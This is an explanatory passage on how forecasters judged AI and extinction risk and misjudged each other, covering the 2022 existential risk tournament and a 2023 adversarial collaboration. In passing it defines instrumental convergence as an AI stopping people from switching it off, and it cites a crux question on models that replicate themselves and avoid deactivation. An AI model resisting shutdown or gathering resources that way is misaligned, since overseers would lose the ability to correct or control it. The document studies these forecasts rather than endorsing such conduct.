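An error alone doesn't show whether the guesser was pulled towards her own view. To measure projection, researchers can compare her error with the gap between the two sides, with all three numbers in log-odds:

projection = (guess − other's actual) / (own − other's actual)

The result is 0 if she guesses correctly and 1 if she gives her own forecast as her guess. A negative result means false polarization.

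For example, suppose a forecaster's own number is 20%, the other group's actual median is 0.12%, and she guesses 1%. (These figures are also only an illustration.) In log-odds:

(−4.60 − (−6.72)) / (−1.39 − (−6.72)) ≈ 2.13 / 5.34 ≈ 0.40

Her guess lies 40% of the way from the other group's view to her own, and it overestimates the group's odds by a factor of more than 8. Applied to percentage points, the same formula gives 0.88/19.88, or about 4%, which would suggest that she had hardly projected.

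If she had guessed 0.01% instead, the measure would be −0.47, which indicates false polarization. A guess of 0% would also give −0.47 if the researchers counted it as 0.01%, but −0.90 if they counted it as 0.001%.

The measure also becomes misleading when the two sides nearly agree. Someone whose own forecast is 0.15% and who guesses 1% for the same group gets a score of about 9.5, because the formula divides by the tiny gap between the two sides. She has made a large mistake, but it can't have come from assuming that the group thinks as she does. For people this close to the group they are predicting, researchers should report the plain error in log-odds.

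Even a plausible 0.40 doesn't prove that her own view influenced her guess. She might have guessed 1% whatever her own view, because it is the smallest number she normally uses. Researchers can check this by comparing members of the same camp. If those who forecast 40% themselves guess higher for the other side than those who forecast 5%, projection becomes a better explanation than a shared habit of writing 1%.

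## Predictions of other people's forecasts in the 2022 existential risk tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate how likely various disasters were to strike humanity by 2100 and to predict what the other participants would say. The Institute called this the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future. The organisers counted 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though some accounts swap the two numbers. They classed people as experts based on their publications and work history in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons.

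The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, where they discussed the questions and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then mixed the teams, and in the last stage each team read what another team had written. Participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

The organisers advertised for people who had studied existential risk and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also describes bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other people's forecasts accurately, but doesn't give the amount paid for an accurate prediction.

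*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report on whether faster science is worth its dangers, explains the prediction task. Participants forecast an event, then predicted what superforecasters and experts would each say. Their predictions about their own group provide a baseline for judging their predictions about the other. Karger and colleagues used the term "shadowing" in their 2022 plan for such tournaments to describe pairing a question about events with one about other people's answers.

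### What the groups forecast

A "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000, so humanity could count as extinct with a few people still alive. The table shows each group's median forecast. The nuclear figures come from a reader's comment on the Institute's announcement.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' odds as a multiple of superforecasters' |
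|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.5 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, though, the ratio between the groups' odds is nearly as large for nuclear war as for AI. The experts gave much higher odds in both cases, and the percentage-point gap is larger for AI mainly because the probabilities are higher.

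*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other during months of argument, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of them still didn't want to change their answers.

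### Who misjudged whom

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. These participants also projected their views onto others, overestimating other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

These proponents are not the same group as the experts. Peter McCluskey, who later wrote about the tournament on LessWrong, was one of the more worried superforecasters in it.

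The paper's abstract gives the direction of the proponents' error but not its size, and doesn't report how well superforecasters predicted the experts. If superforecasters underestimated the experts by a similar factor, each side assumed the other was more like itself than it was, but if they predicted the experts well, only one side misunderstood the other. It would also help to know how much the least worried participants overestimated everyone's forecasts, because a careless guess about a number as small as 0.38% will usually be too high.

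The Institute also ranked participants by how well they predicted others' forecasts, and compared the best fifth with the worst fifth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives both groups' own forecasts of extinction from any cause. Among superforecasters, the best predictors put the risk at 0.4% and the worst at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

This could mean that less worried people understood the debate better, but people with unusual views would also predict others poorly if everyone made the same mistake of assuming that others agreed with them. To test the second explanation, the table shows the error in log-odds that each group would have made if its members had given their own forecast as their guess for everyone else, using the medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

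| Group | Own forecast | Error about superforecasters | Error about experts | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, best predictors | 1.1% | +0.10 | −1.75 | 0.92 |
| Experts, worst predictors | 32% | +3.84 | +2.00 | 2.92 |
| Superforecasters, best predictors | 0.4% | −0.92 | −2.77 | 1.84 |
| Superforecasters, worst predictors | 7% | +2.01 | +0.16 | 1.09 |

If every expert had predicted that others shared her own forecast, the experts' ranking would have been the same. Someone at 32% is far from both medians, so she would have done about three times as badly as someone at 1.1%.

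For the superforecasters it would produce the opposite ranking. A superforecaster at 7% who assumed that everyone agreed with her would be almost exactly right about the experts, and would beat a colleague at 0.4% who did the same. Since the 0.4% group actually did better, its members probably did know more about other people's views. The alternative is that the score depended mostly on predicting fellow superforecasters, where 0.4% is the better guess. (This is a rough check on one question, and the Institute's ranking may have drawn on many.)

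*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argues that the best predictors plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. This is one of its reasons for giving about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters, rather than the experts, are right. But participants were predicting numbers, so an expert who answered 32% could know every sceptical argument and still be wrong about how many people found those arguments convincing.

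### Misjudging people and misjudging events

In 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risks. These results do not suggest that the most worried participants were simply poor forecasters, which should have made them bad at predicting events as well as people.

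Participants with high estimates of risk tended to be worse at predicting other people's forecasts but no worse at predicting events. The two scores seem to measure different things, though the best evidence would come from comparing each participant's scores on both. This matters because Karger and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to trust measures based on other people's judgments only where they had been shown to work, for example by predicting what happened. The 2025 results give no reason to think that people who were good at guessing others' forecasts should also be trusted more about extinction.

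Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate overall. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the rules do well on those.

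The parity hides a difference on AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
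| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields.

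The AI results also complicate the claim that people disagreed about the long run but not the short run. The original tournament report, which McCluskey quotes, found little or no separation between superforecasters and experts on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY questions about 2030. Yet the experts gave more than double the probability that superforecasters did to the scores that models actually reached. Two groups can have similar medians even if one gives much more probability to surprising results, so comparing only the medians would have missed a disagreement about how fast AI might improve.

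### Confirming evidence or like-minded company

Karger and colleagues try to explain why participants didn't change their forecasts. If participants had weighed the evidence methodically and updated their probabilities as the rules of probability require, four months of argument should have brought them closer together. The researchers think the result makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. Forecasters can be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2024 within two years, but nobody will check their forecasts for 2100 in time to matter to them. This would explain why the proponents made extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

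Carelessness caused by remote feedback is a less convincing explanation of participants' errors about other people. Guesses about other participants were the only long-range questions with an early answer, and the organisers were testing bonuses for getting them right, so participants should have been careful here. The explanation needs another step. Perhaps someone who has gathered mostly confirming evidence thinks the case is overwhelming, and so expects others to find it at least fairly strong.

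Forecasts can also diverge over time without bias. McCluskey suspected that much of the disagreement was over whether rising benchmark scores show that AI is becoming generally intelligent or only that companies have tuned it for narrow tasks. Two people who disagree about that could expect the same scores in 2030 but completely different outcomes by 2100, even if both searched for evidence fairly.

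McCluskey's own account suggests a simpler reason for misjudging other people. He wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent advances in AI were mostly hype. When he met them in the tournament, he wasn't ready to explain why he thought AI was underhyped. He could see why they thought so, since anyone who followed AI through the news would have seen 75 years of inflated promises.

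This is one man's recollection, but other evidence fits it. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken extinction risks seriously. Forecasting communities also differed from each other. In summer 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30% on a question much like the tournament's, while the superforecasters put it at 9%. Someone who knew forecasters mainly through Metaculus could have badly overestimated the superforecasters' forecasts even if she had no wish to confirm her own opinion.

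Another participant commented on Astral Codex Ten that he broadly agreed with McCluskey's criticisms of the tournament, but from the opposite direction. He thought that most of the AI-concerned camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with substantial critiques of their view. If he was right, each camp had heard only a weak version of the other's case.

If people were wrong about others because they had rarely met them, as the company explanation holds, their guesses should have improved during the tournament even though their own forecasts didn't change. There is less reason to expect improvement under the confirmation explanation, in which people were protecting a belief. Comparing guesses from before and after the discussions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

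The discussions may have been too thin for a fair test, though. Participants complained of waiting more than a week for replies, of teammates who were just anonymous usernames, and of hasty notes that were hard to follow. One said that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. The dropout rate was 51% among experts, compared with 19% among superforecasters. A biology expert who stayed said he just went along with everyone else's predictions on AI.

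### Odd incentives and tiny numbers

Nobody can be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, and survival would provide little evidence about how high the risk was. Suppose someone thinks the true risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is equally likely to be 3% or 0.38%. If AI hasn't caused extinction by then, she should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 50.7%.

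Astral Codex Ten points out that most of the money was for other things, such as persuasive arguments, nearer-term events and correct guesses about other participants. People might have given careless or dramatic forecasts of their own because accuracy wasn't rewarded, but that doesn't explain their wrong guesses about others, since correct guesses were rewarded. The pay for persuasion might explain those errors if it made participants optimistic about changing minds. A proponent who expected her arguments to work would have predicted higher numbers from her teammates than they ended up giving. This is speculation, but it would produce the error that Karger and colleagues found.

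Small probabilities are difficult to estimate. The Institute also surveyed the public, and people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One reader of the announcement suspected that the format caused the difference, because people usually see percentages between 5 and 95 but see odds for things like lotteries. Another thought that examples of very rare events had probably lowered the answers more. An Institute employee, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since experts had already thought about their numbers and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would be larger than the eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

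Some participants may just write larger numbers than others when they mean "very unlikely". When the tournament asked about natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, the third of participants who were most worried about AI put the chance of one by 2100 at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Views about AI seem unlikely to explain this difference. But if a person habitually writes a number ten times higher than her neighbour's when both mean "very unlikely", she will probably overestimate her neighbour's forecasts as well as giving higher ones herself.

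Researchers could test this by checking whether the proponents overestimated other people's forecasts for asteroids and AI by the same factor. If they did, their error would not be specific to AI. The Institute found that the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of risk, which is what a general habit would produce.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the same pattern as a sign of bias, because pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophes. But a person could also hold a considered view that civilisation is fragile and apply it to both volcanoes and AI. That view would be a crux of the disagreement, and people who debated only AI would never reach it.

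### Looking for the hidden crux

Most of these explanations don't need a hidden crux. Habits such as seeking confirmation or writing 0.1% instead of 0.01% can keep two people disagreeing without any particular belief being responsible. Unfamiliarity with the other side is closer to a hidden crux. McCluskey had overlooked the superforecasters' belief that AI was overhyped, which drove their forecasts, but they had stated it openly, so it wasn't hidden.

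McCluskey had one success, with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causes and effects. McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and the man then accepted that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey thought the man probably had other cruxes like this one that he never got around to describing. If so, nobody could have found them by reading his forecasts, or even his written explanations.

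After the tournament, the Institute asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median forecast for extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, which in log-odds is just under half of the distance to the experts' 3%. The timing of AGI explains an even smaller share of the gap, because the experts' forecasts would presumably rise too under the same assumption. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens once AGI exists.

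The tournament had no question on whether or when AI would become far more capable than people, as Astral Codex Ten notes. The post's author guessed that superforecasters might give this only about a 50% chance even if AGI arrived, and that they must expect an AI disaster to leave survivors more often than he did. McCluskey wanted to discuss how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, and at what point it would become dangerous if its goals were wrong. He attributed about half of the disagreement over AI's impact to differing views on how powerful AI would become this century.

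Participants did not have time to find out who was right. The tournament had 59 questions (the Institute's count of 172 presumably treats different dates as separate questions), and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and to look at more if possible. McCluskey would have dropped nearly all of them to discuss the main cruxes. The participant who had criticised the AI-concerned camp said that covering so many questions did little harm where people differed only in degree, but was a serious problem for AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals. The Institute then arranged a follow-up exercise that focused more on AI and put much more effort into finding the sources of the two camps' disagreement.

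## The 2023 study in which both sides summarised each other

The follow-up gave 22 people eight weeks, in April and May 2023, to work out why they disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They call the exercise an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, under rules both sides accept. Such rules usually require each side to describe the other's view fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change its mind. The study therefore comes close to an ideological Turing test, although nobody had to pretend to hold a view they didn't share.

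### Who took part and what they did

The organisers picked eleven "skeptics" from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. For the "concerned" group, the organisers wanted eleven people who would probably put that chance above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

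The published results use aliases for all participants, from A to K for skeptics (Ash, Blake, Claire) and from P to Z for concerned participants (Pascal, Quentin, Riley). Several skeptics disliked the implication that they weren't worried. Gus, for example, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

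The organisers assigned the skeptics more preparation. They asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, along with other material on AI risk, and most of the skeptics attended three question sessions with specialists. The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments each side had made.

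### The case for low risk

Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the answers under headings and illustrated each heading with quotations. The table shows the number of people they quote. These are minimum figures because some quotations are only examples.

| Argument for low risk | Skeptics quoted | Concerned participants quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction would take many steps | 5 | 2 |
| Killing everyone is hard | 2 | 5 |
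| The case for danger is mostly theory, with little evidence | 2 | 6 |
| People can make AI safe or keep it under control | 3 | 2 |
| There is little reason to think AI will want to harm many people | 4 | no heading |
| 2100 is too soon | 5 | no heading |

The first three arguments match closely. Gus mentioned the number of steps that would have to precede extinction, and Yael, from the concerned group, wrote that "extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that several things would all have to happen. James and Pascal, on opposite sides, both wrote that killing everyone is "really" hard. The match on control is looser. Skeptics expected researchers to make AI safe through testing and restrictions, while the concerned group thought skeptics expected dangers to become apparent early enough for people to fix them.

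The concerned group's summary has no heading for the argument about what AI will want, but two of the group's members mentioned it. Zoe wrote that killing everyone probably requires an AI that actively wants to, and Yael wrote that there may be no point in doing it. The researchers put both remarks under the heading about the difficulty of killing everyone.

The larger mismatch is over timing. James thought that AGI is much harder to build than experts believe, and Flint thought that AI would first need a major physical presence in people's lives. Neither view appears directly under the concerned group's headings. Under the heading on lack of evidence, Vincent and Wesley came close when they both mentioned reasons to doubt that AI will speed up economic growth as dramatically as their own side expects.

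Better matches appear later in the published results, where Rosenberg and colleagues quote the same final survey in their discussion of timelines. Quentin thought the skeptics' "most interesting and helpful point" was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy. Zoe wrote that selling AI and fitting it into the economy is much harder than building impressive demonstrations. So at least two of the eleven concerned participants had picked up the argument that integration could be slow, though the summary of their answers has no heading for it.

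The counts also suggest that the groups emphasised different arguments. The skeptics' quotations are mostly about the number of steps and the date, while the concerned group's are mostly about missing evidence and the difficulty of killing everyone. That difficulty matters to the skeptics, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which wouldn't require hunting down the last survivors. The median skeptic still said only 1%, about eight times the skeptics' final forecast for existential catastrophe, while the median concerned participant said 32%.

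### The case for high risk

The other list uses two technical terms. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

| Argument for high risk | Concerned participants quoted | Skeptics quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is a hard problem | 4 | 3 |
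| Incentives make developers careless | 3 | 2 |
| Progress is very fast | 2 | 4 |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to something this new | 2 | 3 |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | 2 | 2 |
| Survival requires many things to go right | 1 | no heading |
| Powerful technology that people understand poorly is risky in itself | no heading | 1 |
| Unlikely disasters still deserve great caution | no heading | 2 |

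Skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern. Claire wrote that nobody knows what AGI will make possible, so people should plan for the worst. That is a good argument for someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000, but someone who thinks it is 1 in 4 hardly needs it, because a risk that large would justify a lot of effort without a special rule about caution. The skeptics may have credited the other side with the argument most likely to persuade a skeptic, as an impostor does when he picks the argument that troubles him most.

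A more innocent explanation is that the survey asked for each side's *best* arguments, so the answers are partly steelmen. Claire could have known that the concerned group relied on other arguments and still have thought that this was its best one. In the other list, concerned participants may likewise have mentioned the difficulty of killing everyone because they found it the hardest point to answer.

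The skeptics' summaries don't include Yael's argument about survival, which reverses the skeptics' own argument about the many steps to extinction. If catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 41%. Two people could agree on most of the details and still give very different probabilities because one lists the steps to disaster and the other lists the steps to safety. The argument would be a good candidate for a crux that the skeptics missed, but Yael is the only person quoted as making it, so it may not have mattered much to the rest of the concerned group.

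Some summaries contain slips that aren't visible in the headings. When Flint summarised the concerned group's arguments, he wrote of "super-sentient" AI. The concerned participants' own entries are about goals, incentives and technical difficulty, and none mentions sentience. A concerned judge would probably have guessed that an outsider had written Flint's summary. It's less clear that Flint had misunderstood anything important, since Gus, who also wrote about sentience, remarked that one might just call it independent agency.

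Blake came closest to imitating the other side. He wrote his summary as an annoyed opponent would, complaining about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" and their attachment to past frequencies and slow timelines.

### A comparison without blind judges

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason the groups disagree. The researchers call this moderate evidence, which seems about right.

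The comparison is less strict than an ideological Turing test because the researchers made it themselves. They knew which side had written each answer, and they wrote the headings that make the lists look alike. They could have put Yael's remark that there may be no point in killing everyone under the skeptics' argument about what AI will want, which would have made the lists match better. A stricter reader could have separated the two groups' points about control, which would have made the lists match less well.

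Blind judges would remove that freedom. An organiser could mix the skeptics' own arguments with the concerned group's summaries of them, remove the names, and ask other skeptics which are genuine. The written answers already exist, so this would require only new judges. It would also show how often skeptics reject arguments by real skeptics, an important baseline in Libresco's contests.

Pooling the answers by group makes the result look better than any one person's understanding. If six people each know a different argument, the group's list is complete even though none of them could explain the whole position. Yael appears under three of the four headings in the concerned group's summary of the skeptics, while Riley appears under none. Riley may have written an excellent summary, but we can't tell from the pooled list.

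The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, not whether it understood them. Among the skeptics, seven were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Those answers could reflect politeness or effort as much as understanding. In their comments, some participants said that the other group was misunderstanding their arguments or had its facts wrong.

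Rosenberg and colleagues also accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise, which may take longer to achieve. The lists are good evidence that each group had heard the other's main arguments, but much weaker evidence that a typical participant could have predicted what someone on the other side would say about a new question.

### Forecasts before and after

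The forecasts for existential catastrophe hardly moved:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. This narrowing overstates the effect of the arguments, because the skeptics didn't clearly move towards the other side. Their median forecast rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

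In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a change unrelated to the skeptics. One better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to outcomes in which AI takes control without causing a catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

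Scholars who join adversarial collaborations seem to report more shifts in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of such scholars described some shift in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify either way. But these scholars can run studies together and look at the results, whereas the forecasters were arguing about the year 2100 and could not expect a result within eight weeks.

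Eight weeks of summaries and calls did not bring the forecasts much closer together, which counts against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't heard each other's main arguments. They could still have had a crux that neither had put into words, and the organisers spent much of the project looking for one.

### Events that would change people's minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the cruxes and hour-long forecasts on four. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and what they would forecast for existential catastrophe if it happened.

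The question that would bring the most pairs of opponents together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The researchers illustrated its effect with Blake and Yael, who started 22.7 percentage points apart:

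- If the finding comes, Blake goes from 0.20% to 0.22% and Yael from 22.9% to 30.5%, so they end up about 30 points apart.
- If it doesn't come, Blake stays just below 0.20% and Yael falls to 19.4%, so they end up about 19 points apart.

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. With a compromise figure of 22%, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they measure the reduction on a different scale.) Most of that one-point reduction comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

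A result this small doesn't rule out an important crux, because a typical skeptic's forecast was too low for any one event to look important in advance. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of it rising above 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Participants also had to think of the questions themselves, so any crux that none of them had noticed was probably left out.

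The answers are more useful as evidence about trust. Both groups gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment would agree on a solution that should work in principle. Such agreement would cut the concerned group's median forecast to 2%, but the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds.

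If the median superforecaster from the tournament gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction when asked again in 2030, the median skeptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. A finding by METR that models had the dangerous abilities would also raise the skeptics' median to 1%, although the skeptics thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding.

Rosenberg and colleagues connect these answers to a broader difference in outlook. The skeptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted forecasts that depend on a long chain of reasoning. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such reasoning, and started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This difference may well be a crux, but both groups had identified it, since both listed the lack of evidence among the skeptics' best arguments.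 They understood the objection equally well and disagreed about how much it should count.

The concerned group was so divided on one question that an outsider would have had no single view to predict. The researchers asked what participants would think if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Six concerned participants said they would become less worried, and five said they would become more worried. Some thought such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming.

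### 2045 and 2450

The groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The researchers defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The researchers asked both groups when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom, out of eleven, answered "never". The groups were so small that each median is one person's date, and some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad, but a difference of 405 years is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

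It wasn't obvious why people who expected powerful AI this century would expect humans to stay in charge for several centuries more. The researchers went back through the skeptics' written explanations and held follow-up calls with three of them to find out. The skeptics argued that:

- important tasks will still need people even after AI can do more than 95% of them, as has happened with self-driving cars;
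- physical skill will take longer to develop than intellectual skill, and an AI needs it to gain power over physical resources;
- AI may run out of the training data it needs to match people at everything;
- society may choose not to use powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive.

The groups differed on the last possibility, that by 2100 someone will have developed powerful AI but it won't be in wide use. The median skeptic gave this a 20.4% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

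Participants also estimated when AI might first cause any of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the concerned group puts the total risk at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups disagree less about whether AI will do great harm than about when. The table supports them, but the groups also come closer because the list of bad outcomes is much broader than existential catastrophe. How much of the agreement comes from the longer period depends on whether the gap is measured in odds or percentage points. The concerned group's odds are 208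 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, about 6.5 times for any bad outcome by 2100, and 1.6 times for any bad outcome by 3023, so the broader list narrows the gap more than the extra centuries do. In percentage points, the broader list widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the extra centuries then narrow it to 10.

### Whether timing was a missed crux

The argument that 2100 is too soon is missing from one list, and the groups' dates for losing control to AI are four centuries apart. These facts don't by themselves show that the concerned group had overlooked the skeptics' real crux.

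The mismatch between the lists is too weak to support that conclusion. Five of the eleven skeptics appear under the heading about timing. If none of the eleven concerned participants had mentioned timing, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. Counting Quentin and Zoe makes the comparison five against two, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 36% of the time. Checking six headings for a mismatch also makes it more likely that one will turn up by chance. And since each person could name only three arguments, a concerned participant may have left out timing because three others seemed better.

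There is more evidence that timing matters to the skeptics' forecasts. James said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected AGI to take a long time to build, then more time to develop bad goals, and then a long time to try to kill everyone. The skeptics also gave higher figures for later centuries, which fits his account.

Faster change alone wouldn't bring the skeptics close to the concerned group. The closest test is the question about 15% growth before 2070, which the skeptics gave a 2% chance and the concerned group 43%. If such growth happened, the median skeptic's forecast for existential catastrophe would rise from 0.10% to 0.5%, while the median concerned participant's would be 26%. Explosive growth isn't the same as AI taking over from humans, so a better-chosen condition might have a larger effect. Still, these forecasts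 suggest that most skeptics would also need to change their minds about what goals powerful AI will have, or about how well people will control it.

Skeptics raised the crux of timing throughout the discussions, and Blake included it in his imitation of the other side's complaints. At most, some concerned participants missed how much it mattered, or which part of the timeline was in dispute. Someone who had heard that skeptics think "2100 is too soon" could easily have assumed that they doubted powerful AI would arrive by then, when they gave that a 90% chance.

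The final survey couldn't reveal that mistake because it asked for arguments instead of numbers. The organisers could have asked each concerned participant to predict the skeptics' median chance of powerful AI by 2100 and their median date for AI displacing humans. Quentin, who had noticed the point about delay, might have guessed 90% and a date centuries away. A colleague who guessed 30% and 2120 would have broadly understood that skeptics expect slower progress, but missed their belief that humans could stay in charge for centuries after powerful AI arrives.

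## How well short- and long-timeline forecasters understand each other

The large studies of AI forecasters grouped people by expertise or by how dangerous they thought AI was, not by timelines. But someone can expect AGI by 2030 and think it will be safe, or expect it in 2080 and think it will probably kill everyone. The two groups in the 2023 study agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, though their dates for AI displacing humans were 2045 and 2450.

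The most worried participants in 2022 overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk, but we can't infer from this whether short-timeline forecasters misjudge the long-timeline camp in the same way. Methods such as settling definitions first and asking for conditional forecasts also apply to timelines. The nearest evidence on timelines comes from published forecasts, a few public exchanges and a survey. None of the exchanges used blind judges, and in none of them was either camp asked to predict the other's median.

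### What each camp is forecasting

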